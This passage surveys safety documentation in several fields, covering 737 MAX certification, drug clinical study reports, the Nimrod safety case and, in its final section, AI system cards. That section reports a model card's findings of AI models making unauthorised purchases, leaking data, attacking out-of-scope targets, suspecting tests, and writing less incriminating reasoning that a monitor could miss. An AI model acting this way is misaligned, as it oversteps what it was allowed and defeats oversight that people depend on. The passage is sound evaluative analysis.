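His explanation is that regulators really rely on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for millions of hours, and investigators learn from the accidents. Concorde, which departed from the standard design, made only about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash, while the 737 family made about 232 million flights in the same period.

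Reactors don't offer this advantage. About 400 were operating in 2011, and their designs varied widely, so experience with one is a poorer guide to the next. Nuclear regulators have to rely more on tests and models, which Downer thinks cannot support the regulators' claims about very rare accidents. By this argument, a reactor's safety analysis report is a weaker basis for approval than an equally complete airliner file, because the airliner's reviewer also has the record of earlier airliners.

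The MAX built on one of the longest service records of any airliner, but that record covered only the features that had not changed. No earlier 737 had flown with an angle-of-attack sensor controlling MCAS. Downer acknowledges that even modest innovations carry some uncertainty. If approval rests mainly on similarity to older aircraft, reviewers most need to trust the file's account of what has changed. Boeing's 2013 plan made that account less informative.

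### The 2020 reform act and delegation since then

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires a company seeking approval for an airliner to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The company must disclose how the system works, what it is for and how it can fail, and must submit its safety assessment. It must also report any failure that it expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results. These duties apply even if the FAA has delegated the approval. The act would have covered MCAS, and Boeing would have found it much harder to justify keeping the 2012 simulator result to itself.

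Under the Act, the FAA now also approves designees individually, and their employer may not forbid them to talk to FAA staff. The agency must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings that depend on those assumptions. A reviewer could therefore ask for the evidence behind a four-second reaction time before delegating the safety assessment.

A legal right to speak to the regulator may not be enough for an employee who fears for her job. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its designee unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish designees through pay or furlough ranking.

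The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it also began to let Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, a task the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and FAA inspectors do this work in alternate weeks. The certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. An inspector who checked a new MAX against its approved design in 2018 would have had no reason to object to MCAS, because the FAA had already approved it.

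## Clinical study reports and independent reanalysis of drug trials

Boeing's slow simulator result stayed inside the company because no specific rule required Boeing to hand it over. Drug companies have less room to hold back their test results. To get a drug approved, a company must give regulators a clinical study report on each important trial, accounting for the patients who died, fell seriously ill or dropped out. Until about 2010, hardly anyone outside the companies and the regulators could read these reports, and doctors relied on journal articles a few pages long. Independent researchers have since used the reports to overturn or weaken some well-known conclusions about drugs they had no part in developing.

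### What a study report contains

Most reports follow ICH E3, a guideline that regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on in 1995. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it in 1996 as *Guideline on Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports*. It is not legally binding, but it lists nearly everything regulators routinely want, so that regulators have fewer questions later.

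| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Protocol | The plan for the trial, with every amendment |
| Analysis plan | The comparisons and statistical tests that the company chose in advance, and any later changes |
| Results | The size of each effect and its uncertainty, including an analysis of all patients with data |
| Harms | The side effects and other adverse events, with a written account of each death and serious event |
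| Patient listings | Individual patients' measurements, adverse events and reasons for leaving the trial |
| Case report forms | The forms on which doctors recorded what happened to patients, at least for those who died, had serious events or left because of adverse events |

Most of this is evidence, but the company also has to give reasons for the trial's design. It should explain why it compared the drug with a placebo or with an existing treatment, and how it chose the doses. If it used an unusual measure of success, the guideline suggests describing "alternatives considered but rejected". The company should also discuss what any unwritten practices imply for the results, such as doctors keeping out very ill patients whom the protocol would have allowed to join.

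Parnas and Clements advised software designers to tidy up the history of a design when they document it. A drug company is not supposed to do that with a trial. If it changed its main measure partway through, the report should give the date, the reason, the people who decided and the results they could see at the time. This history matters because a company that picks its measure after seeing the results can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose such a drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and the company tries 20 independent measures. The chance that at least one of them looks positive is

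1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Patients who leave early create a similar problem. In an invented antidepressant trial, 100 people take the drug and 100 take a placebo. In the drug group, 70 people finish and improve by an average of 12 points, while 30 quit after improving by 4. In the placebo group, 90 finish and improve by 10 points, while 10 quit after improving by 4.

| How the analyst treats people who quit | Drug | Placebo |
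|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Use their last score | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Assume they went back to where they started | 8.4 | 9.0 |

The drug looks useful in the first row, nearly worthless in the second and slightly worse than nothing in the third. A reader can work out the second and third rows from the patient listings, but not from the first row alone. Under the guideline, a study report should include enough individual data for regulators to repeat the critical analyses.

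### What the journal articles left out

Two researchers who had worked on a review of the influenza drug oseltamivir collected 78 study reports, many of them formerly confidential. The reports covered 90 trials of 14 products and totaled 144,610 pages. The typical protocol was 62 pages long, and the typical listing of individual patients' results on effectiveness was 447. The written evaluation of benefits was typically 13.5 pages long, and that of harms 17. For one large trial of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the study report had 8,805 pages for every page of the journal article.

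Even these researchers rarely had a complete report. They could read the original protocol for only 40 of the 78 reports and the patient listings for 29. They obtained completed case report forms for only one trial, covering a fifth of its patients. Their sample was also not random, because nobody outside the industry and its regulators knew how many reports existed.

A long report can still lack the numbers a reviewer needs. In 2013 staff at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses drugs for the country's public health insurance system, looked for such gaps in documents from 101 trials for which companies had given them full study reports. They listed 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects, and checked whether each document gave enough information to judge an outcome for bias and include it in a pooled analysis. The study reports did so for 86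 percent of the outcomes, compared with 39 percent for journal articles and public trial registries combined.

Unpublished trials accounted for only part of the gap. Fifteen of the 101 trials had no public source, but the study reports were also more complete than the articles when IQWiG compared the two for the same trials. The share of outcomes that were complete in the study reports ranged from 57 percent for quality of life to 100 percent for deaths.

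The sample may make the industry's reports look more complete than they typically are. Companies supplied them voluntarily, and IQWiG did not receive a full report for 62 percent of the trials it had wanted. If companies held back their poorest reports, the true figure would be lower than 86 percent. IQWiG's staff also depend on access to full reports for their work and openly campaign for it. They measured whether the reports contained the information, not whether it was correct or how often it would change a conclusion.

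IQWiG had already reviewed the antidepressant reboxetine, whose maker had not published the data on about three quarters of its trial patients. When IQWiG's researchers included the missing data, the drug no longer looked better than a placebo.

### Oseltamivir

Governments bought large stocks of oseltamivir (Tamiflu) to prepare for an influenza pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Governments bought the drug partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia, and in 2006 reviewers at Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, agreed that it did.

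The Cochrane team's conclusion relied heavily on a single article that pooled ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that journals had published only two of the ten in full. The team asked Roche for the missing data but declined to sign the confidentiality agreement that the company at first wanted. They then left the pooled article out of their review and concluded that the remaining evidence could not show whether the drug prevented complications.

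The team obtained parts of the study reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which had begun to release such documents in late 2010. The agency did not hold all the appendices and would not ask Roche for them on the team's behalf. Roche supplied fuller reports in 2013, after years of public pressure.

The clinical study reports contained facts missing from the published articles. Two published trials recorded ten serious adverse events between them, three of which the company classed as possibly related to the drug. One of the articles reported no serious events related to the drug, and the other did not mention the subject. In some trials, the placebo capsules had caps of a slightly different colour, which might have let patients or doctors guess who was taking the drug.

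The Cochrane team published its analysis of 20 oseltamivir trials in 2014. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. Fewer patients taking it reported pneumonia, but most trials had not confirmed the diagnosis properly, and the benefit was not significant in trials that recorded it on a more detailed form. The drug caused vomiting in about one patient in 22.

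Other researchers disputed this. In 2015 a group with funding from Roche analysed individual patient records from nine trials. Among patients whose influenza was confirmed by tests, 0.6 percent of those on oseltamivir went to hospital, compared with 1.7 percent of those on placebo. The group counted only these patients because, it reasoned, an antiviral drug cannot help people who have some other illness. The Cochrane team preferred to count everyone because it suspected that oseltamivir weakened the rise in antibodies that some of the tests relied on. If so, some infected patients on the drug would have tested negative and been excluded from the comparison, while similar patients on placebo stayed in.

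A 2023 pooled analysis of 15 trials again counted only infected patients and found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. But very few patients in either group went to hospital, so a modest benefit is still possible. More inside information from Roche probably wouldn't settle this, because its own trials had too few serious cases. The study reports did let outsiders see exactly where they disagreed.

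The FDA had been more cautious from the start. Its approved label for doctors stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent the serious bacterial infections that can follow influenza. The regulators had thus seen the weakness in the evidence years before the Cochrane team did, probably because they had the trial data rather than the article about the trials.

### Study 329

Study 329 compared the antidepressants paroxetine and imipramine with a placebo in 275 adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, paid for the trial. Martin Keller and his colleagues published the results in 2001 and described paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalyzed the trial and concluded that neither drug was effective and both caused more harm than the placebo. According to Applied Clinical Trials, it was the first reanalysis The BMJ published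 under an initiative to correct abandoned or misreported trials.

The study report was enough to refute the claim that paroxetine worked. GSK had put the report online after New York's attorney general sued the company in 2004. Paroxetine did not clearly beat the placebo on either of the protocol's two main measures of success. On the main depression scale, patients improved by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The article's favourable conclusion came from other measures, which Keller and his colleagues later said they had chosen before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. But Le Noury and colleagues found no document that gave a scientific reason for the changes.

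The harms were harder to judge from the report. Before a company can count adverse events, someone has to translate each doctor's notes into a standard term. In Study 329, the company's staff put suicidal thoughts and behaviour under "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. In an invented example, a doctor writes that a girl swallowed twenty tablets after a quarrel. A reader who sees only "emotional lability: 1" in a table cannot tell that she might have tried to kill herself.

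Le Noury and colleagues therefore asked for the original case report forms, which ran to about 77,000 pages. GSK let them view the forms only through a remote computer connection. The team spent about 1,000 hours on the forms of roughly a third of the patients and found adverse events missing from the study report's listings. The journal article had reported suicidal or self-harming behaviour in 5 of the 93 patients on paroxetine, the study report in 7, and the reanalysis in 11.

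The new count also depended on judgement. Some members of the team had worked as paid experts for people suing drug companies, so a sceptical reader might distrust their coding as well as GSK's, but the team published its data so that others could recode the events. Recoding takes clinical experience, which many psychiatrists outside GSK have. In this case, the outsiders mainly lacked access to existing records and the time to read them.

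### Reading the report and rerunning the analysis

The FDA expects companies to submit patient-level data in a standard electronic format, and its statisticians routinely rerun the main analyses. Under ICH E3, only the United States asked for a complete archive of individual patient listings. According to the trade article *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*, European reviewers have worked mainly from clinical summaries and study reports, whose format does not directly allow further analysis. They do not receive patient-level data by default, but the European Medicines Agency's main committee can request it (Rueckbeil 2024, *Clinical trials raw data pilot*).

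The FDA's review of antidepressants for young people shows what a regulator can do with such data. FDA staff reviewed Study 329 in 2002 and considered it a failed trial, 13 years before The BMJ published the reanalysis. They also noticed the odd term "emotional lability" and asked GSK what it covered. The FDA then gathered 24 trials of nine antidepressants and had suicide specialists at Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing which patients had taken a drug. About 4 percent of the young people on antidepressants had shown suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2 percent on placebo. In October 2004 the FDA ordered its strongest warning for all antidepressants.

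No single company could have done this analysis, because each had too few patients in its own trials and did not have its competitors' records. Although the FDA knew less than GSK about how paroxetine was developed, it knew more about how antidepressants as a group affected adolescents.

Still, rerunning the numbers seldom seems to change whether a drug gets approved. When the two agencies compared 107 applications both had handled between 2014 and 2016, they had eventually reached the same decision on 98 percent. This could mean that a good study report is usually enough, or that European reviewers may benefit from a check they do not perform themselves, because companies write one set of reports for both agencies and know that the FDA will check the calculations. Approval decisions are also a crude measure, because reanalysis can change a warning or a recommended dose without reversing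 the approval.

Europe has begun to test the American approach. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, from September 2022 to December 2023. In a survey, 83 percent of participants saw some added value in having the data at the start. They reported insights missing from the summaries, and fewer questions to companies because reviewers could find some answers themselves. They thought detailed analysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweighed their risks. Among those who used the data to choose trial sites to inspect, 93 percent saw a benefit.

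This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the companies had volunteered, the participants were judging their own project, and the survey did not compare their decisions with those of reviewers who had only the reports. The pilot also showed that European regulators were short of some skills, especially statistical programming and modelling how drugs move through the body and act on it. People can learn these skills in universities or at other regulators, without joining the company that made the drug.

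By June 2025 the pilot had included ten applications, and the agency had extended it until further notice (Psarelli, 2025, *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*). The agency expects to analyse complex applications, and those from companies that do not cooperate, more closely than others. The European Commission has proposed that companies submit patient-level data with every new application, but Psarelli estimated that the new law would not take effect before 2028.

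### What the public can read in 2026

EMA adopted its main publication rule, Policy 0070, in 2014. Under it, the agency publishes the clinical documents that companies submit to get a drug approved across the European Union. Mondaq lists these as clinical overviews and summaries, study reports, protocols, blank case report forms and descriptions of the statistical methods. The policy also provides for the release of patient-level data, which the agency has not started to publish.

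The policy lapsed for most drugs at the end of 2018, when the agency was preparing to move from London to Amsterdam, and the COVID-19 pandemic then prolonged the break. Publication resumed in September 2023 for drugs with new active substances. *Clinical Data Publication (Policy 0070) relaunch* (Quigley, 2024) describes the second stage, which added other new applications and major extensions to new uses from the second quarter of 2025. The second stage includes applications that the company withdrew or that the agency's experts opposed, so readers can also learn from failures. It excludes generic drugs and biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines.

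EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency published 5,370 clinical documents from 92 applications that year. The annexes to EMA's annual report put the total at more than 2.4 million pages, nearly 98 percent of them in the part of the application that holds the study reports. Anyone can also ask the agency for other documents. Of the 732 requests it received in 2025, 336 came from drug companies and 137 from universities and research institutes. The companies presumably wanted to learn from their rivals' files, which suggests the files contain something useful to people who did not write them.

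Since 2019, Health Canada has published similar clinical documents after deciding on a drug, and it releases reports on older drugs on request. In 2018, a federal judge ruled in favour of a researcher who had taken the department to court because it would give him study reports on oseltamivir and other products only if he promised to keep them secret.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more detailed data than any other regulator but publishes the least of what companies send it. It does post its staff's reviews of approved drugs, which often include their reanalyses. In 2018 it started a pilot program to publish parts of study reports, but only one company took part, and the FDA ended the program in 2020. In July 2025 it began releasing the letters in which it tells companies why it will not yet approve a drug, starting with more than 200. Outsiders can now read the FDA's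 judgement in these letters, but they still lack the data needed to check it. An earlier study by FDA staff found that when companies announced such decisions, they left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness.

A publication rule does not ensure that what companies publish is complete. European law separately requires trial sponsors to post a summary of their results in a public registry. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of the results due were missing by the autumn of 2026. But regulators do not appear to check whether the posted files contain everything the law requires, and earlier research found that some contained no basic outcome data.

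### Why reviewers can manage without the molecule's history

A study report contains little about why chemists designed a molecule as they did. ICH E3 allows at most one page to place the trial in the drug's development. Other parts of the application cover the chemistry, manufacturing and animal tests, but companies need not explain there why they rejected similar molecules. The public normally sees even less, because Policy 0070 covers only the clinical documents. As an exception, the agency has been releasing some data on manufacturing quality for two COVID-19 vaccines.

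Reviewers can usually do without this history because a trial tests the finished product on the kind of people who will use it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. If two groups of patients differ only in whether they took the drug, a difference in their health is evidence about the drug, regardless of its inventors' reasoning. Reactor reviewers have no such test for a severe accident, so they must judge a calculation instead. The closest counterpart to a drug trial in AI is an evaluation, in which testers give a model set tasks and record what it does.

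Trials are much less informative about rare harms. If a harm has probability *p* for each patient, the chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives, approximately,

*p* = 3/*n*.

A trial of 3,000 people in which nobody's liver fails still cannot rule out a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If a million people later took the drug, about a thousand could have liver failure. This is why regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. At this stage, a chemist's worry about one part of the molecule could help reviewers know which side effect to watch for.

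Reviewers also need to know the reasoning behind a drug's design before anyone takes it. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate immune cells directly. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six were seriously ill and several of their organs began to fail, though they survived. Investigators found no mistake in how the antibody was made or given. The monkeys were a poor guide because some of their immune cells lacked the molecule that the antibody targeted, which the makers did not know. But the file did describe what the antibody was meant to do, and an immunologist who gave that more weight than the monkey results would have had grounds to start with a far smaller dose. In 2007, EMA advised companies to base the first human dose of such high-risk drugs on how the drug is expected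 to act, as well as on the highest dose that seemed safe in animals.

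## The Nimrod aircraft's safety case

A drug company writing a study report follows a detailed guideline, but a builder writing a safety case has more freedom. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides such a case into a claim about the system; evidence about its design, development and testing; and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. A prescriptive standard such as DO-178C mostly specifies the evidence. In a safety case the builder chooses the argument too, and the reviewer has to judge whether it is good.

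### A three-step argument

Suppose a compartment in an aircraft contains fuel couplings and a pipe that carries very hot air. An invented safety case might argue in three steps that the compartment will not catch fire:

| Step | Claim | Argument | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No fire will start in the compartment | A fire needs fuel to touch hot metal, so either of the next two claims is enough | Claims 2 and 3 |
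| 2 | Fuel does not collect there | Mechanics would have noticed and reported any leaks | Ten years of leak reports |
| 3 | Fuel cannot touch hot metal | Insulation covers the whole pipe | Inspections of five aircraft |

A reviewer could object that five aircraft may not represent the fleet, or that mechanics might wipe up small leaks without reporting them. Step 1 has a less obvious weakness, because it assumes the two protections fail independently. If the pipe cracked, the escaping air could damage the fuel seals and tear the insulation, and both protections would fail together. An engineer who had seen such a pipe crack would probably think of this sooner, but someone outside the design team could also think of it.

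The builder could have argued instead that an automatic system would put out any fire, and the reviewer would then have asked about extinguishers. Either argument would give good grounds for the claim but not prove it. Rushby notes that there is no generally agreed way to judge how strong such an argument is.

### From reactors to military aircraft

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) write in *Safety Cases* that the British nuclear industry was developing safety cases by the 1950s. *Regulatory reform*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the concept in law to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Chemical accidents at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy in the 1970s led regulators to apply it to other major hazards.

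The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended combining safety cases with prescriptive rules. Peter Wilkinson, who then worked for the British offshore regulator, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rules alone could not have kept up with the technology, and that even similar-looking platforms usually differ in design and equipment. Standards for railway electronics, road vehicles and radioactive waste now also recommend safety cases, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

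The term "safety case" was in use before safety cases included an explicit argument. In the 1990s researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin to develop methods and diagrams for setting out each step of such an argument. In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft, including some that had been flying for decades.

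### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a duct that carried hot air between the engines so that the crew could restart one in flight. The duct ran through a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

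The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The review's executive summary traces the danger to three design decisions. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, and the company that succeeded it added a branch for a cooling system in about 1979 and a permanent system for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

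BAE Systems, which had inherited the design from those companies, wrote the first two parts of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

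BAE Systems listed the fire hazard as Hazard H73, but left it both "Open", meaning not shown to be under control, and "Unclassified". It left 40 percent of all its listed hazards Open and 30 percent Unclassified. For many of these hazards it only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

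The ministry's team and QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading the reports. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later approved the work without reading any of the reports.

The ministry's team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who had led the team, later said the analysis had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. Such ratings usually combine an accident's severity with its likelihood, so a low estimate of the likelihood can make even the loss of an aircraft look acceptable.

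### Lost knowledge, haste and the assumption of safety

The aircraft was more than thirty years old by 2001, so some knowledge of its design had probably been lost. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old military equipment were often "archaeological exercises" in decades-old paperwork. They described the equipment as its designers had intended it and did not account for its age.

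John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at York, had advised against recreating the safety case that the original designers should have written. They wanted safety case writers to look for hazards in the equipment as people now used it, and to decide which needed action first. American reactor operators spent millions recovering their designers' reasons because they needed them to alter their plants safely, but a reviewer asking whether an aircraft might catch fire can often start by inspecting it.

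Identifying the hazard on the Nimrod required little searching through old records. The duct could reach about 400 degrees, the fuel couplings were in the same bay, and the fleet had a history of leaks from the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended, part of the hot-air ducting burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

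Lost design knowledge might be more relevant to the question of how the fuel got there. Haddon-Cave concluded, partly from new evidence, that it had most likely overflowed during refuelling. The engineers who designed the refuelling system may have known of this route without recording it, or may never have noticed it. But anyone preparing the safety case could have seen that any fuel in that bay was dangerous without knowing its exact route.

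The crews who flew the Nimrod and the engineers who repaired it at its base, RAF Kinloss, probably had the most useful unwritten knowledge of the aircraft. The builder's corporate successor wrote the safety case without help from any of them, and very few of them knew it existed.

An assumption did more damage than any missing drawing. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a fire of this kind. By the same rule that limits what a drug trial can show about rare harms, the true rate could still be as high as

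3 / 300,000 hours = 1 in 100,000 hours,

or one fire every ten years. The old record was also a poor guide to the future, because the Nimrods were ageing and the air force was using them more heavily, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

The ministry had also weakened its own checks. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation pursued a 20 percent cut in costs while the ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and full airworthiness audits lapsed. In 1998 an internal team had warned that the Nimrod force was short of people and losing experience. In the notes of a meeting about the team's report, the warnings were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Baber told Haddon-Cave that he had sometimes felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures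 partly explained, but did not excuse, the failures of Baber's team.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave used the phrase "paper safety" for a culture in which people put documenting the safety of equipment ahead of making it safe. Consultants wrote long military safety cases, sometimes to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that the writers had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was right.

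Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about the rail industry when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove crash of 1999. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said auditors "tended to chase paper trails".

Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep safety cases. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted the services or their regulator to write them instead of industry, with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics. Haddon-Cave said in December 2009 that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Later military guidance, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing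 risks, on the grounds that it "understands the system".

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, wrote the best-known criticism of safety cases, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, which was circulating by 2011. She argues that setting out to show that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is and neglect the rest, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. Regulators who spend months following the builders' argument may adopt the same outlook.

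For the invented compartment, an engineer asked to support the claim that fuel does not collect there might check the leak reports, find few leaks and move on. If she were asked instead to work out how to start a fire there, she would list every way that fuel could get in, and might identify the refuelling system as one source.

Tim Kelly had described several of the same faults in 2008 as traps that authors could avoid. In the "apologetic" safety case, for example, authors explain away a flaw because fixing it would require an expensive redesign. He also warned that impressive diagrams make people overconfident, and that teams often lack anyone with the skill to challenge the argument. On this view, Leveson's criticism describes badly made safety cases. Wilkinson similarly objects that she relied too heavily on the Nimrod, and says British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each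 safety case rigorously because they know about confirmation bias. He is not neutral, because he helped to develop both countries' systems.

Habli and colleagues, also at York, concede more, accepting that confirmation bias is a credible concern while rejecting criticisms based on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

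The Nimrod evidence partly supports both sides. Kelly's defenders can point out that the reports showed the open hazards, so any competent reader would have sent the reports back. But the "Tolerable" rating for H73 fits Leveson's account better, because it made an unfinished analysis look finished. If BAE Systems had given H73 that rating from the start, a reader checking for gaps would have found none there. Replying that bad safety cases are simply badly made also helps little if people can recognise them only after an accident.

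Peter Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist, asked on a mailing list for safety engineers why aviation designees didn't suffer from confirmation bias if it was such a big problem. His point was reasonable, since anyone approving a colleague's work under a prescriptive standard can have the same bias. But the way Boeing staff handled colleagues' questions about MCAS has since weakened the suggestion that designees are immune.

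### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they cannot show what the rules changed.

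Better figures might not settle the question either, because disasters are rare. Suppose safety cases halved the rate of major offshore disasters, from one every ten years to one every twenty. The chance of twenty years without a disaster would be about 37 percent with safety cases and 14 percent without them. Such a record would therefore be only modest evidence that safety cases worked, and one disaster would hardly show that they had failed.

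Researchers have mostly assessed safety cases by asking people for their opinions. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra for HSE, the British safety regulator. It found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. Companies disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost. In another study for HSE, researchers tried to measure the effect of a related offshore scheme for independent verification, but they could not separate it from other influences and relied on interviews instead.

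*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the first documented attempt to use safety cases in healthcare. Writing the safety cases helped clinical teams find hazards, including some that had been hidden, but it took scarce skills and time, and front-line staff could not fix every problem they found. The study relied on interviews and the safety cases, so it does not show whether fewer patients came to harm.

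Habli and colleagues call the overall evidence for the value of safety cases poor, but add that few other safety practices have been shown to work either. Because companies could spend the money on something else, they want researchers to compare safety cases with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards. Habli and his York colleagues also recommend that researchers watch engineers at work to find out how much safety cases help by improving the engineers' understanding of their system. Habli joined Feakins and Morgan in criticising AI safety cases in 2026.

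## System cards and the laws that require AI safety reports

AI developers publish long safety documents too, but until recently they chose the contents themselves. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some of this material, and some of it goes only to officials. The public part is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model.

### From model cards to system cards

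In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers release a short document with every trained model, giving the model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk comes from the whole product and not only from the model inside it. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for reports on their most capable models, while Google prefers model cards and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes". Because there is no common format, a buyer comparing two products may find that their makers answered different questions.

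### What the GPT-6 Astra card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day the company released the model. It contains all four kinds of content, in very unequal amounts:

| Kind | Example from the card |
|---|---|
| Description | A monitor watches for misbehaviour whenever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools |
| Evidence | In simulated office work, 3.0 percent of Astra's runs ended in something like an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, against 8.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol |
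| Reasons | OpenAI released Astra because it respects restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Judgement | OpenAI is "fairly confident" that training did not directly grade what Astra writes in its reasoning |

Most of the card is evidence, some of it detailed enough for an outsider to dispute. In one test, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, a coding tool. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had each model write a new one, with another AI model simulating the tools. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such flags.

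A careful reader can find a weakness in this comparison from the card alone. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. In another section, OpenAI reports that Astra puts less incriminating information in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from Astra writing down less about its misbehaviour. To find out how much, the reader would have to ask OpenAI to grade the same tasks from the actions alone.

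OpenAI did check whether suspicion of being tested had distorted the comparison. In 9.6 percent of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor. When the company left out every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags. The check is useful, but it can't remove cases where a model suspected a test without saying so in its reasoning.

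The card also includes results from outside testers, which are less favorable to Astra than OpenAI's own. OpenAI placed a decoy server near some very hard hacking exercises. Astra never attacked it, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest effort setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a similar test in which Astra appeared to have internet access during a difficult exercise. Astra went after simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. AISI adds that Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, so it may behave better when the targets are real.

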